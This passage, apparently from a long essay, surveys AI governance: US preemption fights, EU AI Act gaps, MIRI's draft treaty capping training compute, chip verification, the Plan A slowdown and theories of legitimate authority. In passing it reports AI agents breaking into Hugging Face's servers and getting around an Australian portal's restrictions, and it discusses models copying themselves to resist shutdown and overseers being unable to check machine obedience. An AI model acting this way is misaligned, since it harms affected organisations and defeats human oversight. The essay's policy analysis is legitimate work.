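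The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't itself cancel a state statute, so the administration still needed court victories or an Act of Congress.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered a compromise in June 2026. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would give CAISI $100 million a year and have it license private auditors, whom frontier developers would have to hire. These auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough to prevent a catastrophe, a much harder test than the one in Illinois. The draft gave them no power to enforce their recommendations, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the version introduced in Congress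 would require companies to do whatever the auditors thought necessary. In return, states would lose the power to regulate the "development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate deployment.

AI safety groups split over this trade. If the aide was right, the bill would create a stronger check than any state has, and states would give up only laws that can't stop a model. But if the federal system failed, states would be unable to strengthen their rules for three years, which is a long time in AI. Some groups also feared that the clause would override laws protecting children. House Democrats opposed the bill, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

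Two Senate bills would also create federal oversight. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would forbid companies to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they joined a Department of Energy testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. A year later Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, puts the maximum penalty at $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a violation lasting a year.

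Anthropic says Congress should override state law only after enacting a federal system at least as strong as the company's own proposals, and only for the functions that system covers. This seems the right order, because even a weak state law is worth having until Congress replaces it with something better.

### Capture and delay

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. AI companies are well placed to do this because they employ many of the people a regulator would need to hire, and Anthropic promised substantial financial backing for its own legislative proposals. Inserra's worry about new companies that can't afford to comply also applies.

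Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt a start-up, which answers part of this objection. The regulator is more likely to be captured by adopting the leading companies' tests and safety frameworks as its own standards, since nobody else has written any as detailed. The rules would then require roughly what those companies already do.

Amodei's model for AI regulation is aviation, where the regulator has trusted the industry too much. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing had not fully told the agency how its new flight-control software worked. An AI regulator that relied on company-run tests could fail in the same way. But the FAA also had the power to ground the aircraft, and it used that power for 20 months while Boeing made changes. No American agency has a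 comparable standing power over AI models.

Regulators are also often criticized for being slow. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation, and in the same essay where he calls for an FAA for AI, he asks medicines regulators to move faster. These positions can be consistent, since he thinks AI itself poses new dangers while AI-designed drugs may be safer than older ones. But even a one-year review would be too slow for AI models, which may be obsolete by the end of it.

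Short deadlines would help only if the regulator had enough staff to meet them. The EU unit that evaluates models had just 36 people when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Legislators also have to decide whether a missed deadline counts as approval, in which case an overworked regulator will let dangerous models through, or as refusal, in which case it will block harmless ones.

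### Thinking inside companies

Product regulators usually step in when a company wants to sell something, but an AI system can cause harm long before then, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers the break-ins. Bot Mutiny quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. It also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. On that reading, the Commission could punish OpenAI for the damage at Hugging Face but could not have stopped the test beforehand.

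The law is also unclear about models that a company has finished testing and its own staff now use. The Act applies to anyone "putting into service" an AI system, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo concludes that internal use can fall within the Act unless the company developed and uses the system solely for scientific research. But the companies with the most capable models are mostly American, and it is hard to argue that a model used only in a San Francisco office has been put into service in the Union.

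A recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. A company that uses an unreleased model to design the model's successor could plausibly call that research, even though people worried about recursive self-improvement most want to regulate this use.

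Amodei's own demands soon went beyond the June framework. In September he called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the idea (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The framework would require companies to disclose the risks of substantially more dangerous internal models, but its remedies concern deployment, and none would clearly let an agency halt training.

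Medicines regulation is a better model for this than most AI proposals. Chemists can create a new compound without the FDA's permission, but before a company first gives the drug to people, it must submit its plans and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. An AI regulator could likewise leave ordinary experiments alone and require notice before the riskiest ones, such as running a highly capable hacking model with reduced safeguards or letting a model direct the training of its successor. OpenAI would then have had to explain its containment measures before the July test. The encryption research would be much harder to regulate this way, because the danger came from what the researchers learned, which did not depend on the models escaping.

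## The case for an international authority

A national regulator mostly has power within its own country, but an AI system can cause harm anywhere. For example, Australian officials had no say over the OpenAI agent that got around restrictions on one of their portals in June. Supporters of an international authority want to give people in every country some protection from decisions that a few companies and governments now make for them.

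Supporters of an international authority also argue that a country that bans dangerous AI alone mostly moves the work abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

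Six governments endorsed the general idea in November 2026 in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. The declaration calls the risks of frontier models "inherently global", but it also says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. That is a better argument for shared rules than for a single world regulator.

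### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley whose leaders expect superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. The draft has 15 articles and borrows heavily from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign it.

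The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so the draft limits training computation instead. Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold for the Sanders and Casar pause. Many models that companies already sell took more than 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using those models but could not train them further by more than 10^23 operations.

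Training runs below 10^22 operations would need no permission. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would need permission, and would have to hand over its training code and data for review and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. A French company training a medium-sized model in Paris would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments.

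A technical staff would manage all this under an Executive Council, which would at first have only two members, the United States and China. Each could veto the staff's decisions. The agreement would have no end date. Under the proposal, a halt might last decades and would be lifted once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

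### Checking how countries use their chips

The limits work only if each side can check that the other is not secretly training a larger model. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, explains that computing power is a good thing to check because inspectors can measure it and few companies have enough of it for frontier work. The brief also notes that computing power is politically contested, because some countries already restrict exports of key hardware to others.

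Under the draft, countries would have 120 days to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into registered data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would spare almost all individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Owners would retain ownership of their chips and could use them remotely.

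Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so a data centre with slow cables can run a model for users but can't easily train a large one. Inspectors could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If these checks didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

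Finding the chips would be harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. For small clusters, the authorities would rely on sales records, police work and whistleblowers. How much certainty is enough is partly a political choice, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) separates this question from the choice of technology. A government that believes one hidden project could end humanity will demand far more certainty than one that mainly fears losing business.

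If someone suspected a secret site, the Council could order an inspection within 24 hours. But the Council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block any inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by having the two countries check each other with their own spies and satellites, and by promising asylum to whistleblowers. Those methods might expose a violation, but they would not give inspectors access to the site.

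### The ban on research

The draft would also restrict research, even research that doesn't need a large computer. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but think the treaty would fail without it. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it roughly sevenfold. If researchers kept making such discoveries, people could eventually train dangerous models on home computers.

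| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Training a model with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Legal with American and Chinese approval |
| Training a model with fewer than 10^22 operations | Legal |
| Running an existing model | Legal, but only on monitored chips if the cluster is large |
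| Inventing much better ways to train general-purpose models | Illegal or monitored, as officials decide |
| Designing more efficient AI chips | Illegal or monitored, as officials decide |
| Funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research | Illegal |
| Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery | Legal |

These rules would apply to a mathematician who worked out a better training method alone with a pencil. Someone who found one by accident would be expected to report it through a secure channel, and officials would keep it from spreading. To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. It acknowledges that a few people exploring a different kind of AI on ordinary computers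 would be much harder to notice.

Users would keep most of their freedom to ask existing models questions. They could probably even look for weaknesses in encryption, which the NSA has asked AI companies to stop doing, unless the results threatened the treaty's own monitoring. But this freedom rested on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research casts doubt on that judgement. If a model can do AI research, its answers to users can break the research ban. The authority would now have to monitor what people ask the strongest models, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

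### How governments could lose the option

A government that rejects such a treaty today might want one later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), published in August by one of the draft treaty's authors, describes 15 possible developments, in four groups, that could make restraint impossible by then.

The first group concerns hardware. Smugglers and ordinary sellers could spread chips too widely for anyone to find them, more countries could learn to make them, or owners could learn to fool the monitoring. In the second group, training limits stop working because developers need less computation, spread a run over many small clusters, or invent a different kind of AI. Estimates of how quickly the computation needed to train a given model falls range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. The draft treaty's two main thresholds differ by a factor of 100. At the slower rate, a model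 that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without permission. At the faster rate, that would take less than 14 months.

The third group begins when somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, including one that could do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to other governments that no copy survived. Publishing the weights would make control harder still, and a model that could copy itself to new servers might be impossible to shut down.

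The last group is political. Societies could come to depend on AI, companies could lobby against limits, and countries could refuse inspections or be reluctant to punish violations. A war between the United States and China would make talks almost impossible. Barnett thinks that lobbying and refused inspections can be reversed, but that new algorithms and dangerous models are almost impossible to undo.

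Because nobody can measure how close any of these developments is to a point of no return, Barnett recommends acting early, in five ways:

- Track existing AI chips, and build location reporting into new ones.
- Keep chip production in a few places.
- Develop monitoring that can tell training from inference and withstand attacks by governments.
- Require AI companies to report capabilities and incidents, and protect whistleblowers.
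- Begin exchanging information with China about data centres and AI progress.

The argument about hidden thresholds is sound, but it would justify acting early at any date. The case for the five steps rests more on the modest burden they impose. Reporting and diplomacy demand little and are useful even to a government that never wants a halt. Restricting who may buy chips and chipmaking equipment is a heavier burden, and most of it would fall on countries and small firms that have little AI hardware now.

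### A plan to slow down together

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, proposed slowing the AI race instead of halting it for a long period. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan, called Plan A, as a recommendation and not a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without such a deal.

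Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the project, says the two governments would jointly control new chips and move existing ones into data centres that each could audit. It estimates that they could find 98.5% of the existing chips. Companies would keep training better models under a capability ceiling that rose at the same pace in both countries. In the mid-2030s they would pause when the models were about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

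The plan avoids a longer halt on the expectation that the deal will eventually break down. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years before the United States left it. A government could also use the missing 1.5% of chips to train a dangerous military AI in secret, though by the plan's estimate this would take more than a decade.

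Plan A also treats researchers very differently than the MIRI draft does. According to Axios, Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose "everything but the model weights" so outsiders can check their work. A critic replying to the AI Futures Project objected that somebody could then publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo answered that limiting what researchers say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader pointed out that if secrecy limited knowledge of such a method to American and Chinese officials, each government could use it without the other noticing.

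Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a more serious objection. Under the plan, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040 while software progress stayed paused. If the deal collapsed in 2040, developers would have 10,000 times as much hardware for a sudden race. Kokotajlo and his coauthors expect the deal to collapse sooner or later, so they can't treat this as a remote possibility. They also describe a longer pause, Plan S, which Kokotajlo concedes might be better.

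### Requests from AI workers, campaigners and the UN

Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies appealed to the US government (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked it to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

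That wording attracted powerful signatories. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them, but reports that the signatories disagreed about what they wanted. The statement is good evidence that people inside rival companies feel unable to slow down alone, but much weaker evidence of what limits they would accept. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has since suggested limiting automated AI research by setting thresholds and encouraging any company that crosses one to move computing power and staff to other work, such as new applications.

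In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. Possible examples included control of nuclear weapons and self-replication without human permission. Such red lines would not restrict most AI development, so they should be easier to agree on than a cap on training. By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

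At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to create, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should use two new UN bodies (a scientific panel and a forum for all governments) to build cooperation (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

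Guterres can only propose a framework, and the General Assembly can't bind countries to AI rules. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them.

Two weeks earlier, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, had gathered a smaller group of signatories for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists six countries that signed, namely Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

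The signatories promised to provide ways to shut systems down, to share warnings about serious incidents, and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the document was too weak. The complaint is fair, since a company could keep every promise and still train whatever it liked. Shared warnings would still have helped in July, when Hugging Face had to investigate a break-in without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

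### Washington and Beijing

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump repeated the point at the UN a year later. That same month, AI executives at the White House signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). American companies are divided. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (Brussels Times, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

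China has been friendlier to international institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. China's accompanying plan gave the UN a central role and promised developing countries better access to AI. The plan did not cap training or offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories, so it was very different from the MIRI draft.

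Astral Codex Ten notes that China is behind in AI, so a verified slowdown that enforced a tie would improve its competitive position. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead. An American president would therefore have to believe that the danger was great enough to justify losing an advantage, while a Chinese leader could support the deal for ordinary competitive reasons. But China would also have reason for suspicion, because keeping chip production concentrated would preserve the export controls that hold its industry back.

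The United States and China have accepted one narrow limit. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required no inspections and did not stop either country from doing anything it wanted to do.

### Enforcement against the strongest members

Sanctions and a shortage of chips could probably stop a small country from building superintelligence. They would work less well against the United States or China, and the draft treaty gives each a veto over any finding that it broke the rules. If one used its veto, the other would have to tolerate the violation, leave the treaty or use force.

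The draft treaty explicitly allows a country, as a last resort, to sabotage another's AI project by cyberattack or bomb its data centres, and treaty members would promise not to retaliate. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is hard to describe as one. A strike on a Chinese or American data centre could also start a nuclear war, the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent.

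Barnett replies that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI projects would probably also enforce the rules. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep distrust. That precedent is encouraging for inspections, but one hidden superintelligence might be enough to defeat this treaty, whereas each side could survive the other hiding a few warheads. The agreement would probably last only while both governments believed that winning the race would be fatal to the winner too.

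### Countries without advanced AI

Most countries could not build a frontier model soon, but such a model would affect all of them. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres wants countries exposed to the technology to have a voice in decisions about it. Xinhua reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, went further and said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

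The draft treaty would let the Council amend it without the other members' consent. A country that objected could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A country that never joined could not normally buy AI chips from members and could still face an attack. Plan A would treat other countries as observers with little voting power, though they would receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth.

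Small countries might still prefer such a treaty to none, since they have no other way to restrain the two powers that endanger them. The draft is also fairer in one way than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which let five countries keep their bombs, because it would deny superintelligence to everyone. But small countries could benefit from the treaty without having consented to it. The Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which would give poorer countries access to computing power and be easier to inspect than scattered machines. This offer would be better if those countries also had votes.

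### Two governments with an off switch

An authority strong enough to prevent superintelligence could abuse its power. Under the draft, the Council might be able to disable chips remotely if it could not verify how their owners were using them. If hospitals and power companies in other countries came to depend on those chips, the United States and China together could threaten to disable the chips. Officials could also use the records on researchers to harass dissidents.

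Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. This reply is strong if someone is likely to build a superintelligence and control it. But they doubt that anyone could control one, and the treaty's powers would exist from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends milder controls that would leave home computers alone for now. If consumer hardware production roughly doubled, however, governments might have to cap it or redesign the chips so they could not train AI.

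More members on the Council would make abuse harder, but because the draft requires unanimity, each member could also block an urgent inspection. Requiring only a large majority to order an inspection would ease that problem, while switching off a country's chips could require broader agreement and a ruling from independent judges. The United States and China would have to give up their vetoes over inspections, which neither is likely to do unless it fears the other's AI more than being inspected.

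## What gives anyone the right to decide

A country with no seat on a council of the United States and China could fairly ask what gives those two the right to decide for it. People could ask the same about a company, a president or a legislature, since each may have power over machine cognition without legitimacy. Political philosophers have several theories of where legitimacy comes from. These theories are about states and citizens, but they also show where each candidate's claim to decide is weak.

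*Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2007) distinguishes the moral power to create duties by giving orders from the moral permission to enforce those orders. A body might have the permission without the power. For example, treaty inspectors might be right to shut down a dangerous laboratory in a country that never joined the treaty, even though the laboratory's staff have no duty to obey them.

### Consent

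The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke argued that nobody comes under another's political power without consent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains. This theory supports developers' authority as long as their decisions affect only them and their customers. A biologist who signs up for a chatbot agrees to the company's limits and can leave. But Hugging Face never agreed to let OpenAI's agents into its servers.

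Governments have a weaker claim to authority by consent, because most people have never agreed to live under theirs. Locke thought that people consent tacitly by enjoying a state's benefits. Estlund objects that people could then consent without realising it, which defeats the purpose of asking for consent. The philosopher John Simmons accepts that a particular state has no right to obedience from people who never agreed to it, even though having a state may be morally better than having none. On this view, neither Congress nor the EU's AI Office could impose duties on a developer that had not agreed to their authority. A treaty would bind the governments that signed it, but not their citizens or anyone else.

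Consent also loses force when it is given under threat. OpenAI agreed under government pressure to restrict its GPT-5.6 models, so its consent may carry only a little weight.

The theory also leaves open which act needs consent. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) mentions an argument that nobody may build superintelligence without the explicit consent of humanity. If everyone must agree, one person can stop a company from building it, but the same rule applied to a government ban would let one company defeat the ban. Choosing between these vetoes depends on whether building a dangerous system is a use of one's own property or an imposition on other people. Consent can't settle that question, and future people can't consent to either course.

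### Democratic authority

The case for letting developers decide relies heavily on what they know. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) calls the step from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund also asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in a debate about giving economists more votes, published by the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006).

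The economist Bryan Caplan answered, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a much better reason than "because there are more of us". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a majority has the right to rule simply because it is larger, but Estlund does not think that. If fairness were all that mattered, legislators could toss a coin between two bills, which would treat everyone equally and cost far less than an election.

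Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. If a jury acquits a guilty man, his neighbours still may not punish him themselves. The verdict has this moral force because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation tend to produce correct verdicts, as people with very different outlooks can see. A democratic law can likewise bind people who are right to think it mistaken, as long as the procedure does better than chance and is the best one that all reasonable people could accept. Most citizens never agreed to this arrangement, but Estlund argues that refusing would be wrong, and that a wrongful refusal has no more force than consent given under threat.

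The test depends heavily on who counts as reasonable. Estlund excludes, for instance, people who believe that their race should rule others, and Caplan suspected that the test came close to a circular defence of democracy. His suspicion would be fair if Estlund disqualified everyone who prefers rule by experts. But the test can also be used against particular experts, since a reasonable person may well doubt that a company with billions of dollars at stake can judge its own model impartially.

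Under this theory, an elected legislature has the best claim to decide, because it hears opponents and votes in public. It can delegate that authority to a regulator if it sets the regulator's task and can take the authority back. Estlund accepts in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that some bosses are legitimate, but says they need a better justification than knowing best. An elected president also has some democratic authority. But the jury comparison counts against the NSA's private requests about cryptography, because nobody argued the other side in public and few people could tell whether the agency's procedure tends to produce good decisions.

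Estlund explains why citizens should obey their own legislature, but not who should be a citizen. Congress, which represents about 340 million Americans, could decide how to handle a risk that eight billion people share. The Knight Institute essay on democratic regulation warns that AI systems can also shape the voter preferences that democracies rely on to regulate them. If people learn about AI policy from chatbots whose makers oppose a bill, the vote on that bill becomes a less independent check on those makers.

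### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that an authority should help people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in full, a body has authority over someone who would probably do this better by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement. The order then replaces that person's own weighing of the reasons. For instance, a factory owner who has reason not to poison the neighbours may do better by following an expert's storage rules than by guessing which chemicals are safe together.

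On Raz's view, a competent specialist regulator has the strongest claim to authority, though it can also justify different authorities for different questions. For example, the NSA's expertise may give it authority over encryption research, but not over whether a company should build superintelligence.

Raz's test also works across borders, because it depends on people's reasons, not their citizenship. If a Californian company would avoid more harm by following the EU's AI Office than by trusting its own staff, it would have reason to obey even though no Californian voted for the office. The test also takes account of future people. People alive now have reason not to ruin the world for their descendants, and an authority can help them act on that reason without the descendants' votes.

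It is hard to know whether an authority performs well. Rost points out that, on Raz's view, people need not understand an authority's reasoning but must be able to judge its record. Medicines regulators have made decades of decisions that people can judge. Nobody has a record of governing superintelligence, and the first serious failure might leave no chance to try again. Developers can be judged on how well they have contained their agents, and the break-ins of summer 2026 made that record worse.

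The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz objects for a different reason. In a democracy, he argues, the people who make the rules are also the people who must follow them. A wise regulator who answered to nobody might improve everyone's conduct and still treat them as subjects.

### A say for everyone affected

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) begins with a Texan billionaire in a Neal Stephenson novel who fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The weather improves in some countries and gets worse in others. The state government doesn't care, and the federal government doesn't notice. A company that builds a superintelligence would be in much the same position. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The idea goes back to Roman law, in which "what touches all similarly must be approved by all".

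The political theorist Robert Goodin has defended a very demanding version, in which everyone in the world gets a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. In *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he argues that national electorates once made sense because people dealt mostly with others who lived nearby. Distance was a convenient substitute for measuring what mattered morally, which was how often, how deeply and how predictably people affected one another. It is a poor substitute now that an AI agent can reach a computer on another continent as easily as one next door.

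Goodin adds that a rival principle, under which everyone subject to a law should have a vote on it, would also give many foreigners a vote. States already claim the right to prosecute people who counterfeit their currency abroad, for example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would go further by allowing attacks on countries that never joined it.

The all-affected principle therefore supports an international authority, though not one that the United States and China run alone. It also supports leaving most private uses of AI to users, since a person who asks a model to improve a poem affects hardly anyone else.

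The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was probably the best available, but worried about where it led. A Latin American friend had half-seriously asked for a vote in US elections, because the results affected his country so profoundly. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, objects that rejected suitors have no vote on whom somebody marries, although the choice affects them deeply. In her view, people affected by a decision often have a claim to have their interests considered, but not to take part in making it. Who should take part depends on the purpose of the practice and on local circumstances, so there is no general answer.

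This objection works well for ordinary product decisions. A company doesn't owe its users a vote on its chatbot's tone, even if a change may disappoint millions of them. But the objection is weak when a system could kill people, because nobody has a private right to risk strangers' lives as they have a right to refuse a suitor.

A worldwide vote is not practical yet, but people can have influence without one. Fung and Gray mention the right to speak and decision-makers' duty to review the effects on outsiders. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, notes that within countries, limits on arbitrary rule and ways of holding rulers to account came long before votes for everyone. An AI authority could start the same way, by warning affected countries, giving reasons and hearing complaints.

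Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* that we can't affect people who live several generations from now, so leaving them out does not violate the all-affected principle. A well-known argument supports this counterintuitive claim. Large decisions change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so a distant descendant can rarely say that a different decision would have left them better off. Extinction is a hard case for this argument. It would deprive humanity of its whole future, but the principle would give that loss no weight because nobody would be born to suffer it.

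### How the five candidates compare

| Candidate | Consent | Democratic authority | Raz's service view | All-affected principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and users | Strong between company and customer, absent for bystanders | Weak | Depends on the company's safety record | Strong for private uses, weak for dangerous systems |
| Executive and security agencies | Weak, especially under pressure | Partial, because officials often act in secret | Strongest on espionage and encryption | Weak for foreigners |
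| Elected legislature | Weak, because most citizens never agreed | Strongest, within its own country | Doubtful on technical details | Weak for foreigners |
| Specialist regulator | Weak | Borrowed from the legislature | Strongest, if it is competent | Partial, if it must consider outsiders |
| International authority | Strong for governments that sign | Weak, unless voters can remove its members | Unproven | Strongest, if every country has a say |

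None of the candidates does well under all four theories. The theories come closest to agreeing about a company that risks everyone's lives for its own profit, because bystanders have not consented, no public procedure has approved the risk, the company has no record of managing it, and almost nobody affected has a say.

A legislature that sets the main limits and leaves technical judgements to a regulator has a good claim to authority on both the democratic view and Raz's. But neighbouring countries would still depend on its goodwill.

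### Authority across a wide gap in ability

All four theories assume that the people giving and following orders have roughly similar minds. Rost drops this assumption and imagines a superintelligent system with authority over humans. The case is favourable because the system tries to carry out its task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty, and humans can limit, suspend or replace it and must renew its authority regularly.

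Rost applies six tests: whether the system's authority is legitimate, whether it answers for its actions, whether people can correct or stop it, whether they can contest its power, whether it stays within its task, and whether society could cope if it failed. The system fails four of them because of the arrangement itself, not because of today's technology. Better design might fix two of the failures. Several systems could check one another so that one breakdown would not be a disaster, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of each system's task.

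The other two failures are more fundamental. Many philosophers think that a government must justify its power with reasons its citizens can follow. Citizens can't do that if the system's reasoning is beyond any human mind. This is a worse problem than hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with them, not even a kind ruler who never uses it. Rost argues that people could not check a system that outperformed them at everything.

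In human institutions, one check can make up for the failure of another. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still see whether prices are rising and appoint someone else to run it. If an AI system far exceeded human ability, people could not follow its reasons, judge its performance or contest its decisions, so several checks would fail at once.

Rost may underestimate how much people can verify without matching the system's ability. A mathematician can check a proof she could never have found. But a decision about war or the economy has no equivalent of a proof, and its effects may take decades to appear.

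The reasoning only partly carries over to humans who govern more capable machines. A superintelligent machine could easily understand the reasons humans gave it, so the problem of justification would mostly disappear. It could also contest their decisions, perhaps far too effectively. Oversight would still be a problem, because humans might be unable to tell whether the machine was obeying. Rost says that checks can already fail together wherever the gap between an AI system and its overseers grows faster than the tools for understanding the system. That threatens people's power over the machine but not their right to exercise that power, just as a town keeps its right to forbid burglary even when a burglar outwits the police.

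Estlund's argument also implies that superior knowledge would not give a machine authority over humans. Raz's view is less reassuring, because if a machine had reasons of its own and judged them better than any person could, human orders would not help it act on them. Humans would then have to justify their control by the need to protect others, much as they justify imprisoning a dangerous person.

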